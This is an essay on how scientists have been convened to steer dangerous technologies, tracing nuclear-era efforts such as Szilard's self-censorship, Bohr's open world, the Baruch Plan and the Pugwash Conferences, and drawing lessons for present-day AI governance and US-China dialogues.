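# Convening scientists to steer artificial intelligence, and the nuclear and biological precedents

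## What it means to convene scientists on a dangerous technology

Convening scientists on a technology means bringing chosen experts together, once or repeatedly, to agree on facts, rules or advice about it. The best-known precedents come from physics and biology. In 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons, and in 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to work out how to handle recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms). Since 2009, researchers, former officials and governments have called similar meetings on artificial intelligence, often citing the older ones as models. The participants usually cannot sign treaties or pass laws, but they hope to have an influence anyway.

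### Why ask scientists

Scientists may be the first to raise the alarm about a danger in public. In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test came down on a Japanese fishing boat, making everyone on board ill and killing one sailor. In Britain the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the wartime bomb project and was studying the health effects of fallout, spent the early 1950s disputing the official view that it posed no serious threat. As the historian John Krige points out in *Article Review Forum No. 852* by Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), the British government had its own secret study, the Strath report of 1954, which gave a dire account of what fallout from a Soviet attack would do. The state therefore already knew about the danger Rotblat was describing to the public.

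Scientists may also believe each other when their governments don't. Rani's case study of Soviet policy in the 1960s and early 1970s, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, argues that Soviet scientists who had met their American colleagues many times had more reason to think them sincere than Soviet leaders had to believe American officials. This trust is personal and doesn't extend to states. R. David Edelman, a former US official with seven years' experience of unofficial US-China talks on AI, said in the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026) that the talks rely on mutual interest because the two governments don't trust each other.

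The third reason is that governments need facts they can't produce themselves. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) argued that officials need an account of how some physical or social process works, what else it affects, and what will probably follow if they act or don't. A minister deciding whether to ban the chemicals suspected of thinning the ozone layer needs this kind of account. Officials can guess at a rival's intentions without help, and raw data alone do little for them. Edelman makes the point more practically, saying that people in government have no time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies".

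According to Haas, some officials consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, and to have someone to blame if it goes wrong. Scholars of organisations expect leaders facing uncertainty to defer to credible advice, while those who study politics expect leaders to defer only to advice that serves their existing goals. Leaders often don't consult experts until there is a crisis.

### Epistemic communities

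Haas's name for the experts who acquire this kind of influence is an *epistemic community*: a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share four things:

- principled beliefs, which give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem and which policies would change it;
- standards for judging what counts as valid knowledge in their field;
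- a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of problems to which they apply their competence, presumably in the conviction that human welfare will benefit.

The combination is what separates such a network from a lobby. In the politics of whaling, the scientists who studied whales were an epistemic community, while the whaling industry's managers and the environmentalists were not. Haas proposed a test: if evidence undermined the causal beliefs of an epistemic community, its members would withdraw from the debate, and an interest group would carry on. (This is a demanding test. It is hard to name many experts who have visibly passed it.)

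A meeting of scientists may never become an epistemic community. At Pugwash in the 1960s, the American and Soviet delegates took nuclear deterrence as their starting point, while some of their Japanese colleagues thought that relying on nuclear weapons to prevent war betrayed the movement's founding ideals. They all feared nuclear war, but they disagreed about policy. It is unclear how much agreement an epistemic community requires, even in the standard example. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credited an American epistemic community with a key role in the international idea of nuclear arms control, but described that community as several factions with common rivals.

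The theory does explain how experts' advice can outlast the occasion on which they gave it. Members of the network take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their way of seeing the problem becomes routine. But Haas himself added the large qualification that the distribution of power between states still limits what experts can achieve. One contributor to the special issue, G. John Ikenberry, studied the economists who helped design the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War and found that expert agreement was possible only in areas away from political conflict. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that the idea had hardly developed and that most research had looked narrowly at groups of scientists, one case at a time.

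### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Diplomats classify meetings by who attends. Track I means talks between governments. In Track 1.5, officials attend in an unofficial capacity alongside private experts. Track II includes only private experts and former officials.

*A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace, explains that officials at a Track 1.5 meeting can go beyond their talking points and float ideas without fear of publicity, and that the channel may survive when formal talks collapse. Track II participants usually know their government's position but don't have to defend it. However, nobody at these unofficial meetings can commit a government to anything. The talks can affect policy only if participants pass the ideas on at home, through briefings, memos and conversations.

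Talks on AI took place on all three tracks in 2026. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) described an informal network of US-China dialogues at think tanks and universities. A Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in August had AI on its agenda, according to the Chinese state media outlet Global Times (*Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, 2026). In September the American and Chinese presidents met in Washington without reaching a formal AI agreement, though US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). By November the two governments were planning an official dialogue on "superintelligence" (AI that would surpass human intelligence), with shared testing methods and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times (*US and China should stay clear-eyed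 on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The order of these events alone doesn't show that the private talks led to the official one.

The labels are also imprecise. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, an analysis by Founders Pledge, which has funded several such dialogues, reports that both sides expect participants to brief their governments afterwards, sometimes through intelligence services. On this account, a useful Track II meeting may have to be Track 1.5 in practice. Similarly, during the Cold War, Jerome Wiesner, the US president's science adviser, went to Pugwash meetings, and Krige doubts that the position he took there depended on whether he attended personally or officially.

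In *The impact of Track Two diplomacy on international agreements*, Jones (2026) finds that Track II rarely leads directly to an official agreement. More often it opens contact between parties who had none, or lets them consider ideas outside formal negotiations. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which began as Track II and ended as Track I, are famous partly because such an outcome is unusual. American and Iranian experts met more often between 1997 and 2005, on subjects their governments could not or would not discuss. In *Track II Diplomacy*, DiMaggio judges that these meetings had a limited effect on official policy.

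### Freedom and coexistence

People who convene AI researchers tend to want freedom and coexistence. Freedom covers free inquiry for scientists, civil liberty for everyone, and protection from domination by whoever controls the technology. Coexistence usually means rival states living together without war, and in some texts on AI it also means humans living alongside AI systems.

In *Fraternity in the age of AI*, a roundtable of experts, technology leaders and scholars appeals to Pope Leo XIV and world leaders for "peaceful human coexistence" and an end to irresponsible racing between countries and companies. The roundtable also opposes unwarranted mass surveillance, social scoring and any monopoly on the benefits of AI. It limits this coexistence to people and writes that AI systems must remain "legal objects, never subjects".

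The aims can conflict. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. This makes the model easier to steer and therefore safer. A scientist who values free inquiry will want to explain such a method openly, and there is a good safety argument for doing so, since an accident in a rival's laboratory could hurt everybody. But a model that is easier to steer is also more useful, including to an army. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, treat this as a real drawback of US-China talks, because knowledge shared for safety may strengthen a rival's weapons, or narrow the gap between competitors until both start cutting corners.

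It is unclear whether secrecy would be any better for peace, because the two formal models that Guest and Williams cite disagree about what happens when rivals learn how advanced each other's systems are. In the earlier model, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, more disclosure makes a technology race more dangerous. In the later one, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, it does so only when a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning. Guest and Williams advise choosing the agenda carefully and discussing independent audits, risk assessment before release, or ways to detect anomalous behaviour, all of which give away little. That seems sensible for a first meeting, but it means that scientists who came to speak freely agree in advance not to discuss some of the methods that work best.

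### Four ways a meeting can matter

The most modest route is **shared facts**. Soviet authorities guarded military information so closely that moderates within the system lacked basic figures on the balance of Soviet and American forces. According to the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whom Founders Pledge quotes, the moderates depended on foreign contacts for these figures, which later helped them win policy arguments under Mikhail Gorbachev.

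A meeting can also supply **ideas that officials adopt**. In the 1960s American scientists came to think that defences against nuclear missiles would make war more likely. The cheapest way to counter such defences is to build more warheads. Defences also work best against the weakened retaliation of an enemy that has already been hit, which gives each side a reason to strike first. The scientists pressed this argument on Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and in side meetings. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which barred each from defending its whole territory.

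Scientists can also practice **restraint among researchers**, which requires no official. In April 1957 eighteen eminent West German scientists declared in Göttingen that they would do no work connected with nuclear weapons, which infuriated Chancellor Konrad Adenauer. Their refusal was relevant to actual plans, since Krige notes that France, Italy and West Germany were discussing a top-secret joint nuclear initiative at about that time.

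Finally, scientists can bypass officials and create **public pressure**. The US State Department's short history of the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere traces its origins to "widened and intensified public attention" to fallout. Rotblat and others had worked hard to draw that attention, but the grim news of the fishing boat also drew it, and it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

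### Why the effect is hard to measure

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the meeting. The missile treaty is the standard success story for Track II, and Rani's study is a serious attempt to test it. Soviet scientists very probably changed their minds because of the Americans, but it is less certain that this changed Soviet policy. Rani considers two explanations about equally likely. In one, the Soviet leaders' technical advisers had already given up on missile defence, so the leaders sacrificed almost nothing by agreeing to limit it. In the other, which is Evangelista's view, the leaders still had hopes for the technology and the scientists' argument was crucial. Rani still calls the case a big win, and one reader of the study reasonably objected that roughly even odds don't support language that strong.

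Comparing many dialogues doesn't show whether talks improve relations, because governments are more likely to allow talks when relations are already improving. Dialogues also differ too much for a standard test, and their funders want to measure different things, as *Best Practices in the Measurement and Evaluation of Track Two Dialogues* observes. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) borrow a distinction between direct influence on state policy and indirect influence on the climate of opinion around it. They think Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may have had direct influence, which is about as firm a conclusion as careful historians reach.

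Part of the trouble is that many of the relevant documents are still secret, and Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, lists the private nature of the conferences among the obstacles to research. Much of the literature therefore comes from participants. Rotblat, a founder of Pugwash, wrote many of the works about it, and most of the publications in Italy come from Francesco Calogero, its former secretary general. Insiders know things that outsiders can't, but it is hard for them to conclude that their own work achieved nothing.

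People also tend to remember and study the successful meetings. A doctoral student working on arms control raised this objection to Rani's choice of case, arguing that a dialogue chosen because it worked teaches little about dialogues in general. Rani replied that the purpose was to see how large the best outcomes can be, since a few big successes may account for most of the value. That is a fair answer for a donor who can fund twenty dialogues and wait for one big success, but it doesn't show how often such successes happen.

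Without a measurement, five questions are still worth asking about any such gathering. Who was invited, and who chose them? The historian Gordon Barrett found that the Chinese Communist Party selected its Pugwash delegates far more for political suitability than for scientific knowledge, though Krige replies that other delegations had national strategies too. Who was absent? Edelman remarks that in United Nations usage "intergovernmental" generally means that companies and civil society are left out, which is awkward for a technology that private companies build. What power did the participants have over the technology? The Göttingen scientists could refuse to do the work, whereas a Pugwash delegate worried about missile defence could only try to persuade others. What did the participants agree on, as opposed to discuss? And what changed afterwards in laws, treaties or daily laboratory practice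 that other causes don't explain equally well?

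## The atomic scientists and the first plans for international control, 1939–1946

Physicists realised that an atomic bomb might be possible before any government had asked them for one, and some of them spent the next seven years trying to control what followed. They tried to hide results from Germany and succeeded on the second attempt. They also urged Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, asked Washington not to drop it on Japan without warning, and drafted a plan for an international authority to own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, but these three efforts failed.

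### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried since 1933 about a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that breaks up releases neutrons that break up others. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists showed little enthusiasm. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable (as the version he then had in mind was), and they suspected that he was after money because he had patented it.

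In January 1939 news reached New York that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard at once asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission quiet, and that Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

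The Columbia group had found the same thing and, under pressure from Szilard, had asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. On 31 March Szilard's friends sent the Paris group a full plan. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support, as did Niels Bohr, though he had doubts.

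Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science. He also expected industrial nuclear power long before any bomb, and the money he needed to develop that power might go to whoever published first. He and his colleagues couldn't believe that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees loosely attached to Columbia. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have carried more weight. Besides, an American news service had just wrongly reported that a group in Washington had already announced the French discovery.

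On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, enough for a chain reaction, and within weeks physicists in Britain and Germany were writing to their governments. Szilard's scheme could at most have gained some delay, so Weart's judgement that it came "within an inch of success" seems generous. German chemists had discovered fission, and manuscripts passing between four countries would probably have leaked, as Fermi, Bohr and the French all pointed out.

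Szilard had more success in 1940. The US government's uranium committee wouldn't impose censorship, but an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard held back his own paper on reactor design and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. His colleague George Pegram got an angry Fermi to withhold a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Then in June the *Physical Review* printed a paper on the first step towards making plutonium, by two scientists who hadn't noticed its connection with bombs. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send every paper on fission to a committee of physicists before printing it, and within a few weeks this committee controlled all American publication on fission.

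This was full self-governance, since researchers set a rule for their own work and no law compelled them. But it succeeded under unusual conditions. France was falling, which changed minds quickly, a handful of editors controlled publication, and the plan did not need the consent of anyone abroad.

### What the secrecy cost Germany

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many, and graphite, a form of carbon, is a convenient one. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The German programme turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart thought publishing Fermi's carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

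Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, have since weakened this story considerably. They recalculated the wartime data because both sides had used a value for the scattering of neutrons in carbon that was about a fifth too low. After correction, the best German graphite had an absorption cross-section (a measure of how likely a nucleus is to capture a neutron) of 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the graphite in Fermi's first working reactor. The German graphite contained more boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons. The Americans made theirs from an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while Germany was short of coke even for steel.

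The withheld measurement therefore probably cost Germany little. It would have suggested that the graphite was at fault and carbon itself was not, but Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found the boron in 1941 anyway. By February 1942 the German army's reviewers knew about it too, and saw no practical way to make anything purer. Imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, before Fermi had even made the measurement. (His figure was close to the modern one almost certainly by mistake.)

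### Bohr's open world

Bohr drew the opposite conclusion from the same physics. He escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, joined the Allied bomb project with the British, and was soon thinking about the peace. He put his case to President Roosevelt in a memorandum of July 1944, from which Bohr (1950) quoted at length in his *Open Letter to the United Nations*. Together with a supplement of March 1945, the argument runs roughly as follows:

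1. Making the bomb will get easier, so any country's lead is temporary, while the danger is permanent.
2. A promise not to compete is worth little if the parties can prepare in secret. Control therefore requires each country to open its science, its major industry and its military preparations to the others.
3. No country would normally accept such exposure, but it might in return for a guarantee of common security against a danger this large.
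4. The bomb therefore makes cooperation easier as well as more necessary, and the habit of openness would help to settle other disputes.
5. The side that is ahead must make the offer early. Once rivals have programmes of their own, the same offer will look like coercion.

Bohr added that scientists who knew each other from before the war could make the first, non-committal contact, which is close to what diplomats now call Track II. Bohr's case depends almost entirely on the third step, and he never said what the guarantee would consist of.

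Bohr saw Churchill on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings. The president of the Royal Society had feared that Bohr's "inarticulate whisper" would be lost on a preoccupied prime minister. Aaserud's *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* calls the interview a disaster. Churchill spent it discussing other matters with his science adviser. Roosevelt was much warmer when he met Bohr on 26 August, and promised to take the idea to Churchill.

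In September the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and initialled a short note rejecting the suggestion that they tell the world about "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb project, with a view to international control. In the full version, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. Churchill suggested to his adviser that they lock Bohr up, or at least warn him that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". His grounds were that Bohr had received a letter from a physicist in Moscow, which he had answered with the help of British intelligence, and had talked with Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who had no clearance.

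Bohr may have misjudged Roosevelt from the start. Frankfurter had told him that the president was impressed. But according to *Bush's Memo of Conference*, a record by Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, Roosevelt had apparently claimed not to know what Frankfurter was talking about. Bush wrote to James Conant, another senior science administrator, that he saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet (*Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, 1944). But in a second memorandum to Conant two days later, he was disturbed that Roosevelt had negotiated with Churchill about the post-war years without asking any of his American advisers. On 30 September Bush and Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years, and proposed sharing scientific information under international inspection. They were moving towards Bohr's position just after Roosevelt had rejected it. So few people had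 seen the Hyde Park note that American officials had no authenticated copy after Roosevelt's death. The secretary of war had to ask London for one, which is printed in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

Zaidi and Dafoe's review of this period, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), reports that historians think Stalin was unlikely to have accepted any form of control. He opposed foreign inspectors and saw scientific exchange as a way of extracting secrets. He also had spies in the bomb project, so telling him about it would have revealed little. This evidence suggests that the early approach Bohr wanted would have failed, but it doesn't quite settle the question, because Bohr's argument was about the period before Stalin fully committed to a Soviet bomb in August 1945, after Hiroshima.

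In 1950 Bohr made his case publicly in an open letter, calling for an immediate offer of full mutual openness, ahead of any treaty on atomic energy. He argued that even a rejected offer would do good, because refusing it would amount to a confession of weakness. He conceded that all this might seem utopian. He refused to join the Stockholm appeal to abolish nuclear weapons, and later the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, because he thought any approach had to begin with openness. The letter didn't appear in Russian until 1985 (Suvorov, 1985).

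### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

By the spring of 1945 the project's scientists in Chicago had finished most of their share of the work and had time to think about how the bomb should be used. In June a committee of seven under the Nobel laureate James Franck sent a report to the secretary of war. The committee argued that secrecy would protect the American lead for a few years at most, that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement needed. It asked for a demonstration on a desert or barren island, in front of observers from the allied nations.

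Officials asked a panel of four physicists, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, to consider a demonstration. The panel answered within days that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, in effect overruling other scientists outside the government's circle.

In July, Szilard petitioned President Truman on moral grounds, and about seventy colleagues signed the final version. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility. Edward Teller wanted to help, but Oppenheimer, who was himself advising on the bomb's use, told him that scientists had no business exerting that kind of political pressure. According to the Nuclear Museum, the petition never circulated widely outside Chicago and Oak Ridge, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, did all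 he could to keep it from Truman. The president didn't see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

Both appeals had to go through a chain of command that Groves controlled, and the scientists could not lawfully go to the newspapers until after August 1945. That autumn about thirty scientists went to Washington to lobby, and the public listened to them with great respect.

### Why the scientists preferred ownership to inspection

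In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare a policy on international control. The committee turned to a small group of consultants, chiefly Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Oppenheimer taught the others how a bomb works and wrote much of the group's report.

The consultants rejected the obvious scheme, which was to let each country run its own nuclear industry subject to inspection. Uranium passes through much the same mines and plants whether it ends up in a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have had to judge what the operators intended. Inspectors would also have fallen behind, because people who only police a technology are slow to recognise new dangers in it, and good scientists rarely want the job.

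Violations are much easier to identify if only an international authority may mine uranium, because any national mine is then a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the mines and refineries, control every activity with a military use, and do its own research, including research on weapons. It would spread its plants among countries so that no one state would hold them all if the scheme collapsed. Countries could run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the authority would have made useless for explosives.

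Denaturing, the part of the plan that only a physicist could have supplied, doesn't work. The plan also required a good deal of goodwill because, as Los Alamos National Laboratory notes in its own account, it relied more on transparency than on immediate punishment and depended on Soviet cooperation.

### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him, but soon regretted the choice. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", in a speech that Williams (2005) revisited for a Carnegie conference on non-proliferation. Baruch had made three large changes to the plan. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Private companies would keep mining and refining.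 The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up little until later.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons, which only the United States then had. Countries would destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect and punish violators under their own laws, and the veto would stay.

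In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed because no control scheme could work without the Soviet Union.

### Why it failed

Some blame Baruch, and his stand on the veto was certainly pointless. The only serious sanction against a country that broke the treaty was war, and a veto couldn't stop the others from fighting one, as Acheson and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace both pointed out. But the first detailed attack in *Pravda* was about the order of the steps, which let the United States go on making bombs through most of the process. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan had the same feature, with the bombs handed over last. Baruch's changes made a difficult offer harder to accept, but dropping them wouldn't have met this complaint.

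Others blame bad faith, and there was plenty on both sides. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. By mid-1946 Washington too was negotiating mainly for propaganda. American indifference came partly from Groves's repeated and mistaken prediction that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, which gave the United States little reason to trade away its monopoly. Bush, Conant and Szilard expected the monopoly to be much shorter, but secrecy rules stifled the debate. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

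Zaidi and Dafoe also identify a problem that would have remained even if both leaders had been sincere. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where the Soviet facilities were, and so what to bomb. Political scientists call this the transparency–security trade-off. It seems to be the best of the explanations, because it doesn't depend on anyone's character or on a wrong forecast. But it assumes that the two sides were enemies, and Bohr argued that an early enough offer might have kept the wartime allies from becoming enemies.

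Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each sufficient to make the plan fail, and that better policymaking alone wouldn't have saved it. They add that this is a single case and that the Soviet side is thinly documented.

### Lessons for other technologies

Zaidi and Dafoe find it surprising that a proposal to hand the atomic bomb to an international body became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. They credit a frightening technology combined with a sense that ordinary politics had failed. Pragmatic officials also helped, but they quickly dropped the idea when it stopped suiting them. One of the paper's more practical suggestions is to look for officials close to leaving office, such as Secretary of War Henry Stimson, who made his strongest plea for international control just before he retired.

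The scientists could shape the plan because nobody else understood the subject, but they had no say in who presented it. They also spent much of 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy in the United States. Secrecy harmed military planning as well as diplomacy. One plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year.

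Zaidi and Dafoe also list ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. Private companies build AI, knowledge of how to build it is widespread, and no event has demonstrated its danger as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than a dangerous AI project. A country that can reliably retaliate gains little from more warheads, but there is no foreseeable point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

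### A Baruch Plan for AI

Some campaigners still want to try a similar plan for AI. Guerreschi (2025), in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, called for a global federal organisation to manage the risks of AI and share its benefits. An assembly modelled on the American constitutional convention of 1787 would write the treaty, with extra weight for powerful states. He argued that the world couldn't rely on China and the United States to define the treaty, because other countries would then refuse to comply.

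The coalition has since changed course. In a later appeal for funds, Guerreschi wrote that "it is all in the hands of two men", Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, and described a campaign to win over about a dozen people who might influence Trump. The coalition is small, with ten organisations, some forty advisers and $60,000 from one funder. Guerreschi lists well-known people who have spoken favourably of the Baruch model, but makes clear that they aren't members. One of them, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, stopped short of endorsing it, calling it "an important avenue to explore".

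Better-written treaties would still face a trade-off between transparency and security, which may be worse for AI than for nuclear weapons. To be sure that a rival isn't training a forbidden system, inspectors would want access to its data centres and perhaps to the model itself. That access could make it easier to steal the model, which, unlike a uranium mine, can be copied. International ownership, which the consultants proposed in 1946, would spare inspectors from guessing at intentions, but they would still have to search for hidden facilities.

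In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI draws a different lesson, that states resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would gain from it, so a treaty should make this politically easier. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. Later history gives this some support. The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952, and from 1957 a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency began to carry out limited measures against the spread of nuclear weapons. It could do this partly because it asked states that already had the bomb to give up very little.

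## The Pugwash Conferences

After the failure of 1946, some of the scientists who feared nuclear weapons decided to start by talking to each other. On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a statement to the press in London with eleven signatures, including those of Joseph Rotblat and Albert Einstein, who had died in April. The statement led to the meeting in Pugwash two years later, and conferences under that name have continued since. The conferences are the usual example of scientists slowing an arms race. The evidence that they did so is fairly good for missile defence and thin for most other cases.

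### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) warned that one hydrogen bomb could destroy London or Moscow, and that fallout from a war with many of them might kill everyone. The signatories said that no expert could rule out that outcome, though they didn't claim it was certain. They also wrote that "the men who know most are the most gloomy".

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto argued that banning the bomb would not be enough. Once a war broke out, both sides would start making hydrogen bombs whatever they had promised, because a side that held back would lose. People would therefore have to give up war itself. The signatories still wanted a ban as a first step, since it would reduce the fear of a surprise attack if each side believed the other was keeping to it. Ten years later, the American scientists at Pugwash were instead accepting nuclear deterrence and trying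 to make it more stable.

There were only eleven signatories, but they still needed three footnotes to agree. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, by then a prominent communist, wanted mankind to renounce war only "as a means of settling differences between States", presumably so that revolutions would still be allowed. He also wanted any limits on sovereignty to be agreed by all. The American geneticist Hermann Muller insisted that any reduction in arms be balanced and cover every kind of weapon.

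The manifesto called on scientists to meet, but the meeting did not take place for two years. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* attributes the delay to organisational and political difficulties. Russell was a firm anti-communist, and he and Joliot-Curie each had links to prominent Soviet scientists. Four of the 22 participants at the meeting, held in Nova Scotia in July 1957, were Soviet.

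### Eaton's money and the committee's rules

Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, paid for the first conference and held it at his lodge. His friendship with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and his public calls for cooperation with the Soviet Union soon embarrassed the American participants, who refused his money and broke with him, as Kraft and Sachse (2020) recount in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*. Other American donors were wary of anything that looked left-wing. Rotblat later said that Pugwash had for many years been "run on a shoestring", as quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's article *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*.

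From December 1957 a Continuing Committee of five, including Russell, Rotblat and the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, decided where to meet, what to discuss and whom to invite. Its working rules were roughly these:

- Participants came by invitation, often on the recommendation of someone who had already attended. There was no formal membership, and an invitation one year didn't guarantee another.
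- They came as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves", as Rotblat put it.
- They could use what they heard but not say who had said it (the Chatham House rule).
- They were supposed to pass useful ideas to their governments quietly, through political contacts.

Conferences lasted three to five days. Participants circulated papers beforehand and argued about them in plenary sessions. The committee also set aside small rooms for unplanned meetings and arranged picnics, concerts and cocktail parties. The committee preferred to settle sensitive business in person or by telephone, and its minutes are often little more than a list of agenda items.

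Communist governments briefed their delegates before a conference and debriefed them afterwards. Western participants had more choice, but they still faced some restrictions. Evangelista and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the US State Department barred advisers to the government's arms control agency from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists under Pugwash's auspices.

Because of this preference for discretion, Pugwash also lost some of its best-known supporters. By the early 1960s the committee had come to regard Russell, the chemist Linus Pauling and Leo Szilard as troublesome, for different reasons, and all three became less involved.

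### Persuading Soviet scientists about missile defence

American scientists had worked out the case against missile defences before they took it to Pugwash. They argued that a defence provokes the other side into building more missiles and gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. The scientists used the conferences to pass this argument on, but Rani finds no evidence that the conferences produced any part of it.

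At the conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, argued that the Soviet Union should have such defences. By the end of the year he had privately changed his mind. British Pugwash, the organisation's UK branch, dates the change to a Pugwash meeting, while Rani gives more weight to informal meetings with Americans between the conferences. Two of the American scientists who saw him before and after thought that these conversations had persuaded him. They were not neutral witnesses, but Millionshchikov also left his own record of having changed his mind.

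He had reasons to resist. The Soviet military still planned to strike first if it saw an American attack coming, so its generals wouldn't be alarmed to hear that defences favour the side that strikes first. Evangelista adds that the Soviet participants didn't at first accept deterrence through mutual destruction, on which the argument rests. They could read the argument in American journals, but only in terms of American interests. In person, the Americans could explain why limits would also be good for the Soviet Union, and they could try again when the first attempt failed.

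*Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) describes how the Americans told their Soviet colleagues in 1964 that defences wouldn't stop a determined opponent, and how they suggested a treaty to limit such defences.

This kind of work went better in a smaller group than at the large annual conferences. Participants at the 1960 Moscow conference proposed a separate US–Soviet study group on arms control, and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side from 1962 to 1975. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, argues that the scientists needed this smaller and more effective forum to have any political effect, and credits it jointly with Pugwash. A good part of what people call Pugwash's success therefore belongs to this offshoot. But the offshoot would have been hard to start without Pugwash, because in 1957 American and Soviet scientists had few personal connections and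 almost no other way to talk about nuclear policy.

### Kosygin's objection

In February 1967, three years after Udaipur, the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin visited London, where the British foreign secretary, George Brown, asked him to consider a mutual halt to missile defences. Kosygin responded by asking what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way", according to an American official's notes from the British record in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967).

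Kosygin said he fully understood that one side's defences would lead the other side to build more offensive weapons. But he thought that if every country could perfect its defences, nuclear war would be impossible and people could live in peace. If governments spent less on defences, he expected them to spend the savings on more offensive missiles. In the same conversation, he said that he didn't want to develop defensive systems because they were very costly, and that the Soviet Union had not made a final decision.

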